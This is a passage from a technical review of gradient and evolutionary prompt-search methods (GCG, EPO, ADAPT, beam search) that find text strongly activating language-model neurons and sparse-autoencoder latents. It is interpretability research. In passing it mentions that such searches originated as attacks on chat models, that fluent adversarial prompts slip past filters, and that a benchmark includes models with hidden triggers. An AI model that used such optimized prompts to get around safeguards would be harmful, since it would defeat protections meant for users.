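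| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Select Correspond with Source ( For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 |

The first two prompts are close to ordinary English and would be enough to suggest what the neuron does. Others show that it also responds to misspellings such as "Exsample" and "exmaple", and to "ejemplo", the Spanish word for "example". Several prompts run two phrases together, as in "ie example" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron responds to several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. This is plausible, but the prompts also differ in many other words, so a direct test would change only the phrase.

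These prompts come from 60 runs with different random starts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6, so at least one run found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron. Someone who ran the search only once might have stopped at 2.4. Many unrelated prompts activate the neuron that strongly, so the link with examples could easily have gone unnoticed. The same caution applies to the six neurons above, which had only one run each.

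#### A neuron that stayed unclear

Finding prompts that strongly activate a neuron doesn't always lead to an explanation, as with neuron 1000 in layer 3. Some of its prompts contained words for parts of a system, such as "nodal", "modules", "element" and "subsystem". Others contained numbered list items, such as "1:" and "2:". The word "depending" also had a strong effect. The neuron's activation depended mostly on the last few tokens, which is common in early layers.

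The "example" neuron has a clear theme once its activation is high enough, but this neuron responded to unrelated things even at its highest activations. The prompts activated it more strongly than any text the researchers had found in a dataset, so a failed search does not explain the lack of a theme. The neuron may have several unrelated functions, or one function that is hard to recognise from a dozen tokens. Thompson and colleagues conclude only that its behaviour is not easy to decipher.

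### EPO on sparse autoencoder latents

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024) applies EPO to SAE latents of GPT-2 Small and an early Gemma model. Its version for Gemma uses 20-token prompts, 750 rounds and 128 new prompts for each of eight fluency weights. It also draws many new tokens from the model's predictions, so that more swaps fit the text before them.

Most prompts matched what the researchers expected from the dataset examples. In one case, they had thought a latent represented something being prohibited, but changed their minds when the search produced prompts that were mostly about meetings.

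Because of the fluency penalty, odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" kept appearing as the first token of the prompt. The model gave these fragments unusually high probabilities after the marker that opens a text, although a person would not expect them there, so the penalty favoured them. The researchers solved this by putting the standard opening of a chat in front of every prompt.

They also searched for prompts that activate two latents at once, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. A plain sum can fail here as it does for images, since activations of 2 and 0 add up to the same as 1 and 1. They instead combined the activations a and b as

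(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

This gives 2 for the first pair and 1,024 for the second. They also added a constant to each activation so that an inactive latent would still have a gradient. If a latent's activation is zero and small changes leave it at zero, every swap has an estimated effect of zero and the shortlist is arbitrary. The search found prompts that activated both latents strongly, but only after the researchers had reduced the fluency penalty almost to zero, and neither latent reached its maximum.

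Cardoso and colleagues compared EPO with GCG on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, and GCG reached the higher activation on 63% of them. This is partly because they judged the prompts by activation alone, while much of EPO's optimization goes toward fluency. They also ran GCG from six separate starting prompts and counted the best result. In EPO, all the prompts compete with one another, and Cardoso and colleagues note that the population soon consists of small variations on a single prompt. The 60 runs on the "example" neuron fit that explanation, since their results also depended heavily on the random start.

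## Why the search gets stuck, and methods that help

A search by token swaps often stops improving long before it reaches the best prompt. Thompson and colleagues added restarts to EPO for this reason, but Graham and colleagues found that EPO often got stuck even with restarts. The run may have reached a local maximum, where none of the roughly 600,000 possible swaps raises the score, so the search has to change several tokens at once to improve. Or there may be a better swap that the program never tried, because GCG and EPO test only a few dozen swaps per prompt in each round. The program then needs a better way to choose which swaps to test.

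### Dead ends for single swaps

Many words consist of two tokens, and a prompt with only one of them usually scores worse than a prompt with neither. Suppose a neuron responds to "giraffe", which the model splits into "gir" and "affe", and the current prompt contains "small dog". With an invented fluency weight of 1, the score is the activation minus the cross-entropy.

| Words in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score |
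|---|---|---|---|
| small dog | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| gir dog | 1.0 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| small affe | 2.5 | 6.0 | −3.5 |
| giraffe | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Replacing both tokens raises the score by 3.5, but replacing either one alone lowers it. GCG and EPO can accept a lower score for a round, but they keep the best of the swaps they tested, and a swap that leaves a broken word will rarely be the best. Testing every pair of swaps is not feasible, since a 12-token prompt has about 165 billion of them.

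Thompson and colleagues describe this trap as a problem particularly for fluent prompts. In the example, "small affe" has a higher activation than "small dog", so a search without the fluency penalty could reach "giraffe" one token at a time. Even without a penalty, a search can fall into a similar trap when the target responds only to a complete phrase, as with the two- and three-token passwords that Graham and colleagues' searches never found.

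In one test, adding a constant fluency penalty to GCG made it worse at finding high activations, although such a penalty could in principle help by keeping the search away from gibberish prompts that don't lead to higher activations. Cardoso and colleagues ran this test in their preprint on ADAPT, a search method described below. They tried penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 SAE latents, most of them difficult, and larger weights lowered the activations across the whole set.

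Latents that respond to a single token cause a different problem, which Cardoso and colleagues compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. A 10-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 500,000 possible swaps. If the latent is measured at the last position, only one of those swaps activates it. A program that tested 32 random swaps per round for 50 rounds would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The gradient can improve these odds, but only if it ranks the right token highly while the latent is still inactive.

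The search can also follow the wrong latent. An SAE has far more latents than the layer has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose latent A has the direction (1, 0) and latent B has (0.6, 0.8). A text that moves the layer's activations 5 units along B's direction puts them at (3, 4), so A's value is 3 even though the text contains nothing that A represents. A search for A may then collect words that activate B. If A responds fully only to a two-word phrase, adding one of those two words may reduce B's contribution to A's value by more than the word itself adds.

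This interference matters most at low activations. A prompt that activates A at 3 may be about B, while one that activates A at 12 probably contains A's own pattern. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that interference and single-token latents explain the difficulty, but they did not measure how many failed searches each causes.

### How well the gradient picks swaps

They measured how well the gradient ranks swaps. For each of 50 latents from all the layers they studied, they replayed the GCG runs that had ended highest and lowest. Along each run, they tried 64 swaps drawn from shortlists of the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and 64 drawn from the tokens to which the language model gave a high probability at that point. These trial swaps did not alter the replayed run, so both sets were tested on the same prompts.

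Shortlisted swaps near the bottom of the gradient ranking were about as likely to raise the activation as those near the top. However, the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so the few very good swaps tend to be found there. With a ranking like this, it makes sense to keep a long shortlist and test a random sample from it, as GCG does.

The shortlist misses many of the helpful swaps drawn from the language model's predictions. Many of these had middling gradient ranks, and some were close to the bottom. Those near the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues certain tokens. A count of successful swaps can't fully establish this, because a language model proposes punctuation very often, and a token that the program tries often will also succeed often.

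The gradient is still somewhat useful. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the part that the gradient ranked higher.

### How much the starting prompt matters

GCG searches that start from the same prompt can end in different places, because GCG tests a random sample of swaps. Cardoso and colleagues measured this on 50 latents from the last three layers they studied, chosen to include many hard ones. They defined a latent's hardness as its highest activation in a dataset divided by the average activation of six GCG prompts over the whole run, so a latent whose prompts averaged half the dataset maximum has a hardness of 2.

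For each latent, they ran GCG three times from a prompt written by a language model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. The median gap between the highest and lowest results from the same starting prompt was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. For a latent with a dataset maximum of 50, the three runs might reach activations of 30, 36 and 40. Running the search several times and keeping the best result is therefore worthwhile even with a good starting prompt.

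The model-written prompt did better than the random one in 62% of the configurations, a modest advantage. The researchers tested only one prompt of each kind, and chose these two because they had the best and worst average results among six starting prompts in an earlier test. The experiment shows that the starting prompt matters, but another model-written prompt might not do as well.

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, also compared two kinds of starting point. They used EPO to find short prompts that move a model's activations away from an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Searches from random tokens tended to end in fragments. Searches from a related phrase, such as "Please answer honestly", gave more fluent prompts that steered the model nearly as well. But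 a researcher needs some idea of what the target is to write such a phrase, and for an unknown latent, the search is supposed to provide that idea.

### Beam search over likely tokens

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right, keeping many unfinished versions at once. It needs no starting phrase or gradient. Cardoso and colleagues tested a simple form of BEAST, a beam search originally designed to attack chat models. At each step, the program drew 32 possible next tokens from the language model's predictions for each of its 128 prompts, measured the target's activation on all 4,096 extended prompts, and kept the best 128. After ten steps, the prompts were ten tokens long.

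The forward pass that measures a prompt's activation also gives the probabilities for its next token, so the program never needs a backward pass. Trying likely tokens also helps the program find words made of two tokens. Once a prompt ends in "gir", the model gives "affe" a high probability, so the program will probably try it at the next step. The prompt with the unfinished word only has to stay among the best 128 for one step.

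Beam search never revises an earlier token. This is a problem when the program measures the activation at the last position, which moves each time the program adds a token. If a latent activates only on the word "foo", every prompt that ends in another word scores zero. The search therefore tends to produce "foo foo foo", even though a different word before a single "foo" might activate the latent more strongly.

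### ADAPT

ADAPT begins with a beam search and then improves the results with token swaps. With the settings that Cardoso and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Start three separate beam searches from a large set of single tokens.
2. Extend the prompts with likely next tokens, or insert likely tokens in the middle. Each search keeps its best 30 prompts.
3. Take the ten best prompts found at any length, and record which of the three searches each one came from. Prompts from the same search form a group.
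4. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between two ways to change the prompts: swaps from the gradient shortlist, as in GCG, or swaps drawn from the language model's predictions.
5. Keep the two best prompts in every group, and give the remaining places to the new prompts that improve most on their own group's best.
6. Return the prompt with the highest activation.

Starting from many single tokens gives the program an early chance to find a latent that responds to just one of them. Inserting tokens in the middle lets the beam search improve the tokens before the last one, which plain beam search can't do. Drawing half the swaps from the model's predictions brings in useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

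The groups keep one early success from taking over the search, a protection that EPO lacks. Suppose one group's best prompt has an activation of 40 and a new version reaches 42, while another group's best has 10 and a new version reaches 16. The second group's new prompt gets priority for a free place because it improved by 6 rather than 2. No group can take more than twice its equal share of the free places.

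ADAPT also penalises unnatural text, but mostly towards the end of the run. The weight on fluency in round t is

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

The constant s sets how quickly the weight rises. In the experiments λ_max was 3, so the weight was close to zero early on, 1.5 at round t_mid and close to 3 at the end. The rising weight lets the search pass through unnatural prompts while it looks for the pattern, then favour more natural versions of what it has found. The program can also exempt prompts from the penalty if their cross-entropy is below a chosen threshold.

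#### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, beam search and EPO on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B. They took 81 latents from each of six layers spread across the model's depth. Within each layer, they balanced the sample by how often, how broadly and how locally the latents were active. The table gives the share of latents on which the method in the row reached a higher activation than the method in the column.

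| | GCG | Beam search | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | – | – | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them works well. ADAPT often succeeded on latents where GCG failed, while the reverse was rare.

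The benchmark supports ADAPT as a whole, but doesn't show how much each part contributes. Cardoso and colleagues report no runs with one part removed, so most of the gain might come from the beam search at the start or from the groups. All the latents also come from one small model.

Some searches fail because no good prompt exists. Cardoso and colleagues also used ADAPT to activate two latents at once, and found that some pairs are incompatible. If each latent responds only to its own narrow set of tokens, no single position can activate both. The search worked better when one latent responded to a particular word and the other to the topic of a whole passage. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is the surname of a Marvel character).

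### Rewriting many tokens at once

Graham and colleagues developed two versions of EPO that can leave a local maximum by changing many tokens in one step. Both run ordinary EPO most of the time and use a second language model at fixed intervals.

In EPO-Assist, the second model is GPT-4o, which receives EPO's current prompts every 50 rounds. For SAE latents, the program ranks these prompts by activation. GPT-4o is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, at least one close copy of the best, and other texts that test different guesses about what the latent responds to. The new texts join the population, which EPO continues to improve by swapping tokens. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from EPO's prompts.

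The choice of helper affects the balance between fluency and strength. When the task was to make a chosen word more likely, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, produced more fluent texts than GPT-4o (average cross-entropy of 5.4 compared with 8.5), but they had a slightly smaller effect on the word's score. GPT-4o stayed closer to EPO's prompts, as instructed, and so kept more of what the gradient search had found.

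EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text by using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the program keeps the 25% of tokens on which the latent is most active. To preserve some of the sentence's structure, it also keeps each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%. LLaDA replaces the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the program keeps the nine most active tokens and about seven others, and LLaDA replaces about 20.

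Both methods could replace "small dog" with "giraffe" in a single step, but neither guarantees an improvement. A token's activation depends on the text before it, so a token that EPO-Inpainting keeps can become less active when that text changes. EPO-Inpainting also needs a separate activation for each token, so Graham and colleagues could not use it when the target was the score of the next word, which is a single number for the whole text.

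### The ContextBench comparison

Graham and colleagues tested these methods on ContextBench, which has 715 tasks. In 205, the search has to find fluent text that activates an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a different word becomes likely at the end. The last ten use models with hidden triggers.

The researchers picked the latents by hand to cover every combination of low, medium and high values for the three properties they sorted by. They left out latents active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. The detailed results cover 102 of the 205 latents, all from Gemma, so they do not show whether the same ranking holds for Llama.

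Each search ran for 150 rounds on prompts of 36 tokens, starting from pieces of web text. The score was the highest activation on any token, divided by the highest activation in a dataset. Only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted.

| Comparison | Share of latents won by the first method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPO against GCG | 92.4% | 86.2% to 97.5% |
| EPO-Assist against EPO | 57.0% | 47.4% to 66.3% |
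| EPO-Inpainting against EPO | 60.0% | 50.5% to 69.6% |
| EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 46.0% to 65.7% |

EPO clearly beat GCG under these rules, but the advantage of the new methods over EPO is much less certain. The interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%, which would mean no advantage, and the interval for EPO-Inpainting only just excludes it. The average activation ratios are also higher for the new methods, at 3.56 for EPO-Assist and 3.79 for EPO-Inpainting, compared with 3.11 for EPO.

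GPT-4o alone can't explain EPO-Assist's results. When the researchers gave it a description of each latent and the strongest dataset examples, and asked it to write activating texts without EPO, its texts produced weaker activations than EPO's on 97.3% of the latents.

All versions of EPO reached higher activation ratios on latents that respond to many different words than on latents that respond to few. This fits the idea that single-token latents are hard to find. However, the dataset maximum used in the ratio may also be easier to exceed for some kinds of latent, so this is not a clean test.

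The evidence for EPO-Assist is stronger on the stories, where it beat EPO 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o did better than both, but it was given the word to make likely, and EPO-Assist's helper was not. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each inserted the desired word directly into the sentence eight times, while EPO-Assist did so twice. None of GCG's story prompts had a cross-entropy in the accepted range.

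### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in the ADAPT preprint, while EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench (Graham et al., ICLR 2026). Both benchmarks used latents from Gemma 2 2B, but their search setups were very different.

| | ADAPT preprint | ContextBench |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6 separate prompts, best one counts | 1 prompt in each of 3 runs |
| EPO population | 6 prompts | 8 prompts in each of 3 runs |
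| Prompt length | 10 tokens for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO | 36 tokens |
| Rounds | 50 | 150 |
| Layers of Gemma | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 | 15 and above |
| Where the activation counts | Last position | Any position |
| Fluency filter | None | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 |

Each benchmark's setup favoured the method that won. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent attempts and EPO only one population. Graham and colleagues treated GCG as EPO with a population of one and ran both methods three times per latent. GCG therefore had only three independent attempts, while each EPO run had eight prompts, and progress on one could help the others.

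The fluency filter also put GCG at a disadvantage. Only 124 of its 306 outputs had a cross-entropy in the accepted range, compared with 754 of 838 for EPO. GCG had no acceptable output for 22 of the 102 latents, so its comparison with EPO seems to cover only about 80. The filter probably doesn't explain all of EPO's advantage, because without it the average activation ratio was still 3.33 for EPO's outputs and 2.18 for GCG's.

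The choice of layers may also have contributed. In the ADAPT preprint, GCG's results got worse towards the later layers, but half of the latents came from layers 3, 7 and 11, where it did comparatively well. ContextBench used only the later part of the model.

Prompt length and scoring position change what the search has to do. When a 36-token prompt is scored at its highest-scoring position, the activating word can appear anywhere, and the search has room to make the surrounding text fluent. If the prompt has only ten tokens and is scored at the last one, the activating word has to come at the end, and every other token has to support it.

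The ranking changed in a second ContextBench experiment, where Graham and colleagues targeted the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest. GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. This experiment also included 2,391 GCG outputs instead of 306, and the extra attempts may have helped GCG, as its six separate prompts probably did in the ADAPT preprint.

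The two results are therefore compatible. ADAPT, or several separate runs of GCG, is a good choice for finding the highest activation on a short prompt, but EPO or one of its extensions is the better starting point when the text must be fluent. Neither benchmark compares ADAPT with EPO-Inpainting. A fair test would give both methods the same latents, prompt length and computing time, and report the highest activations with and without a fluency filter.

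## Strange prompts and what they mean

A token search that isn't kept close to ordinary text usually returns a jumble. For one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, the strongest prompt that Thompson and colleagues found was "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent", with an activation of 6.71. A far more fluent prompt from the same run, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", reached 2.59. It is unclear whether the neuron responds to legal text. The first prompt contains several legal words, but they may be there by chance, and the second mentions neither courts nor licences.

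A strange prompt may show, in an odd form, what the target detects. It may also activate the target strongly because of a quirk in the network, such as how it responds to a combination of tokens that never occurred in training. In that case the words are a poor guide to what the target does on ordinary text.

One of the prompts for the neuron that responds to examples ends in "example f.ie.", which Thompson and colleagues think is most likely an attack on the circuitry that responds to "example" and "i.e.". If they are right, the prompt joins two phrases that the neuron really does respond to, but in a way that no writer would. An ordinary sentence ending in "so for example" reached almost the same activation, so the strange combination adds very little.

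### Why the search returns gibberish

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the problem to what the search maximises. They look for a question q that makes a language model give a chosen answer a. The usual search maximises P(a|q), the probability of the answer given the question, and ignores how likely anyone is to write that question. Bayes' rule takes account of both:

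P(q|a) ∝ P(a|q) × P(q)

Suppose an ordinary question gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and a string of fragments gives it 0.9. The usual search picks the fragments. But if the probability of the prompt as a piece of text, P(q), is 10⁻¹⁵ for the question and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the fragments, multiplying P(q) by the answer's probability gives the question a much higher score. When the target is an activation, EPO's fluency penalty serves the same purpose as P(q).

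The researchers tested this on 371 questions, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Many of GCG's ten-token prompts made the answer more likely than the original question did. One prompt for the answer "Sebastian Vettel", a racing driver, began with "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae.VERSION" and ended with "driver".

Their own method starts from a question written by a second model, which they trained to produce a question from an answer. The method then makes random edits to the question and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, questions appear in proportion to P(a|q) × P(q). For Vettel it returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". A language model judge preferred this method's questions to those of three other methods for 329 of the 371 answers.

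The missing P(q) only partly explains the strange prompts. When the researchers added it to GCG's target and started from random tokens, the prompts were still gibberish. They became much more fluent when GCG started from the second model's questions. A search can therefore return gibberish even when its target favours readable text, because it gets stuck before finding any. The judge compared the new method with searches that started from random tokens, so some of the 329 wins are probably due to the better starting point.

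### Why gibberish works

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used GCG to replace ordinary prompts with garbled ones that lead to similar responses. They sampled responses d₁, …, dₙ to the original prompt p*, then measured how much less likely the same responses were after the new prompt p:

D = (1/n) Σ [ln P(dᵢ | p*) − ln P(dᵢ | p)]

A value near 0 means the model responds to both prompts in nearly the same way. For comparison, the researchers showed the responses to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt.

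| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | D | Prompt found by search | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno | 3.7 |

In the second garbled prompt, the search seems to have found most of the original request in an odd form. The prompt contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess is good English but doesn't ask for two ways.

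The garbled prompts also worked on other models. The researchers took 100 prompts optimised on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, tried them on other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 3. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Prompts that relied on a quirk of one network should not transfer this well, although models trained on similar text may share some quirks. The searches also started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so the prompts may have kept some of the meaningful words. Transfer is harder to test for an SAE latent, because each latent belongs to one model.

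#### Which tokens matter

The odd tokens in garbled prompts seem to matter, not just the few meaningful words. The evil twins study replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token, and this generally changed the responses more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted tokens instead and found that one token usually had far more effect than any other. They note that this agrees with *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which found that such prompts contain several filler tokens and depend heavily on the last token.

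One prompt in the 2025 study replaced a request for the web address of a book recommendation site. Deleting its final "?)." changed the responses most, with a D of 3.68. Deleting "URL" came second, at 2.65. Ordinary prompts follow the same pattern. In the original request, deleting the final full stop had the largest effect, at 4.00. The model begins its response right after the last token, so a large effect there doesn't reveal much about the prompt's meaning.

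The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because one token can dominate a garbled prompt while the others still matter more than they would in an ordinary sentence. The tests also differed, since an unknown-token marker is itself a strange input, and the first six positions often leave out the last token. It is therefore unsafe to dismiss a token as filler without testing it in that particular prompt.

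The 2025 study also looked inside 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. A simple classifier could distinguish garbled prompts from ordinary ones using only a few of the model's activations. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions that the researchers read off each layer were similar for the garbled and ordinary prompts in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and became similar again near the end. Two prompts can therefore lead to the same response while the model processes them differently, which matters if the target of a search is in a middle layer.

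When Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, garbled and ordinary prompts became less effective by about the same amount in most layers. Garbled prompts therefore don't necessarily use a separate part of the network.

The garbled prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that these tokens may give a stronger signal during the search because a model has learned less about them. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search over the whole vocabulary will often pick them.

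#### Many small overlaps

Some strange prompts may work through the same kind of overlap that can send a search after the wrong latent. It arises from superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives the total that other features add to a target as

Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · f_target)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and fᵢ · f_target is the overlap between its direction and the target's. Suppose each overlap is 0.1 and each active feature has an activation of 3, so it adds 0.3 to the target. If ordinary text activates three such features, they add 0.9, and a learned offset of −1 keeps the target at zero. A search might find a jumble of tokens that activates 20 of them. These add 6, so the target reaches 5 although the text contains nothing that the target represents. In ordinary text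 some overlaps are negative and cancel others, but the search can select tokens whose effects on the target are all positive.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found evidence for this mechanism in very small networks. Vulnerability to adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, develop the same explanation using toy models and public datasets.

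The superposition explanation fits jumbled prompts, which combine tokens that rarely occur together. But Elhage and colleagues acknowledge compelling theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Their small networks also can't show how much of a jumbled prompt's effect on a language model comes from overlap between features.

### Whether fluent prompts are more informative

Thompson and colleagues added the fluency penalty partly to keep prompts close to the text that a model normally receives. Graham and colleagues make a broader case for fluent prompts, arguing that they are more likely to occur in deployment, are harder to detect and reveal more about the model's internal mechanisms. The point about deployment is hard to dispute and matters a great deal when testing a model before release. The claim about mechanisms needs separate evidence.

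The correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and human ratings comes from a study in which five people rated 80 rewritten sentences from 0 to 5, with 20 sentences from each of four methods. The raters agreed closely with one another. The figure is a Spearman correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the sentences, and 1 would mean identical rankings.

This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks fluency, at least for sentences of this kind. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the methods, since GPT-4o writes much more fluently than EPO. The raters judged only how natural the sentences were, not whether the sentences helped them learn anything about the model.

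Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a search for activating prompts needs a fluency penalty. They point out that fluency helps attacks on chat models get past filters that block unusual text, but a researcher trying to activate a latent faces no such filter. They also argue that an attack can succeed in several ways, such as by weakening the model's tendency to refuse or by capturing its attention, whereas a latent is a precise target. This second argument isn't decisive, because a prompt may activate a latent either through the pattern the latent represents or through overlaps with other latents.

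#### The rating study

Three people rated prompts for 60 latents to test the value of fluency. Fifty of the latents were mostly hard to activate, and the other ten had an activation ratio above 1. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation of what it detects, the strongest dataset examples and three prompts in random order. The prompts came one each from plain GCG, GCG with a constant fluency penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT.

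| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but nothing more |
| 3 | Understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | Obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples |

For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645), though the link was weaker at low activations. Nearly all prompts with an activation ratio above 1 were interpretable, even though the search did not favour readable text. Adding the fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings.

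One of the three raters was an author, and the authors wrote the explanations. They say they wrote them because some latents have patterns that are hard to infer, but the raters therefore judged each prompt partly against the authors' own view of the latent. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Adding ten latents with high activation ratios widened the range of activations, which may also have strengthened the correlation.

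The study's ratings don't show whether the raters could have found the pattern from the prompt, because they already knew what the latent was supposed to detect. They judged only whether they could recognise it. The rating scale also allowed at most a 4 for a prompt that revealed something missing from the dataset examples.

ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than prompts from either version of GCG. But ADAPT also penalises unnatural text late in its run, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from fluency. It shows that one constant penalty did not help GCG. That penalty may have made prompts easier to read but lowered their activations, so that the two effects cancelled out.

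The evil twins study found a similar trade-off with a different target. For 70 of 100 prompts, the version optimised without a fluency penalty matched the original prompt's behaviour more closely than the version optimised with one. Removing about 15,000 mostly non-English tokens from the 32,000-token vocabulary reduced the number of odd characters but did not significantly improve the match.

Fluency is therefore worth the trade-off when studying what a model may do with ordinary text. For working out what a latent detects, the evidence so far favours finding a strongly activating prompt first and considering its readability afterwards.

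### High scores that miss the point

A fluent prompt can raise the target without helping to answer the researcher's question. In ContextBench's story task, the score is the gap between the desired last word and the original one. In one story, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan to be "sound", and the search has to make "rash" more likely.

To make the word "rash" more likely in the sense of "reckless", a person might write that the politician had ignored expert advice. EPO instead produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so this prompt makes the word more likely in its medical sense. The score can't separate the two senses because it measures only how likely the word is.

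In Graham and colleagues' sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the desired word in eight, used a second meaning of a word in one, and used a conjunction to reverse a sentence's implication in another. With so few stories, the true share in which EPO inserts the word could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

Some of these solutions are more useful than others. Repeating the desired word shows only that repetition makes a word more likely. But in a story about home security, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm, and the likely ending changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". This shows, unsurprisingly, that the model predicts a contrast after "however".

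Graham and colleagues propose a filter that discards any candidate containing the desired word or one of a small set of banned tokens. The filter runs inside the search loop, so the program can keep looking instead of ending with an unusable candidate. Their limits on cross-entropy also remove many jumbled candidates and some repetitive ones.

Neither filter would reliably catch a shortcut like "shingles", just as Thompson and colleagues' ban on "dog" let "canine" through. A sentence with "however" can also be fluent. Graham and colleagues therefore also inspected outputs by hand. When the target is a latent, a ban can remove the right answer, because some latents do respond to a single word.

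### Checking a strange prompt

The simplest check is to replace one token at a time, as Thompson and colleagues did with EPO's prompts. Trying many replacements at each position is safer than trying one, because a single replacement may happen to activate the target too.

Replacing single tokens can miss a cause when a prompt contains two causes. Two hypothetical neurons might both respond to "example" and "i.e.", but one adds up the evidence while the other responds only to the stronger phrase. In a prompt with both phrases, replacing the weaker one would lower the first neuron's activation but leave the second's unchanged, even though the weaker phrase can activate the second neuron on its own.

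| Phrases in an otherwise plain sentence | Neuron that adds | Neuron that takes the stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "i.e." only | 3 | 3 |
| "example" only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |

When the text contains both phrases, removing either one clearly lowers the first neuron's activation. The second neuron's activation stays at 4 without "i.e." and falls only to 3 without "example", so it is clear that the phrases matter only when both are removed. Running all four versions (both phrases, each one alone, and neither) would also help explain "example f.ie.", because it would show whether the real neuron activates more strongly with both phrases than with either alone. The sentence around the phrases should stay the same across the four versions, and the test should be repeated with several sentences in case one of them has an effect of its own.

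Shuffling the tokens shows whether their order matters. In the evil twins study, garbled prompts for Pythia models were much less sensitive to shuffling than the original prompts, while those for a Mistral model were somewhat more sensitive. If the activation persists across many shuffles, the target probably responds to the presence of certain tokens rather than to a phrase or sentence structure.

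Repeating a search from different random starts shows which parts of a prompt recur. It also reduces the risk of missing the pattern. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding it, ten independent runs all miss it only about 3% of the time, since 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. But a recurring token doesn't always help activate the target. The fragments "increa" and "maneu" recurred in searches on SAE latents only because the fluency penalty favoured them at the start of a prompt. Placing a recurring token in a few plain sentences and measuring the target's activation can expose such false leads.

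## Examples taken from a dataset instead

Text from a dataset avoids many of these oddities, because nobody wrote it to activate a neuron. A researcher can run the model over a large corpus of text and read the passages that activate the target most. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as the standard way to study latents. The method needs no gradient and can't get stuck on a local maximum, but it finds only what the corpus contains.

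### Scanning for every latent at once

A scan usually works like this:

1. Cut the corpus into pieces of equal length, for example 128 tokens.
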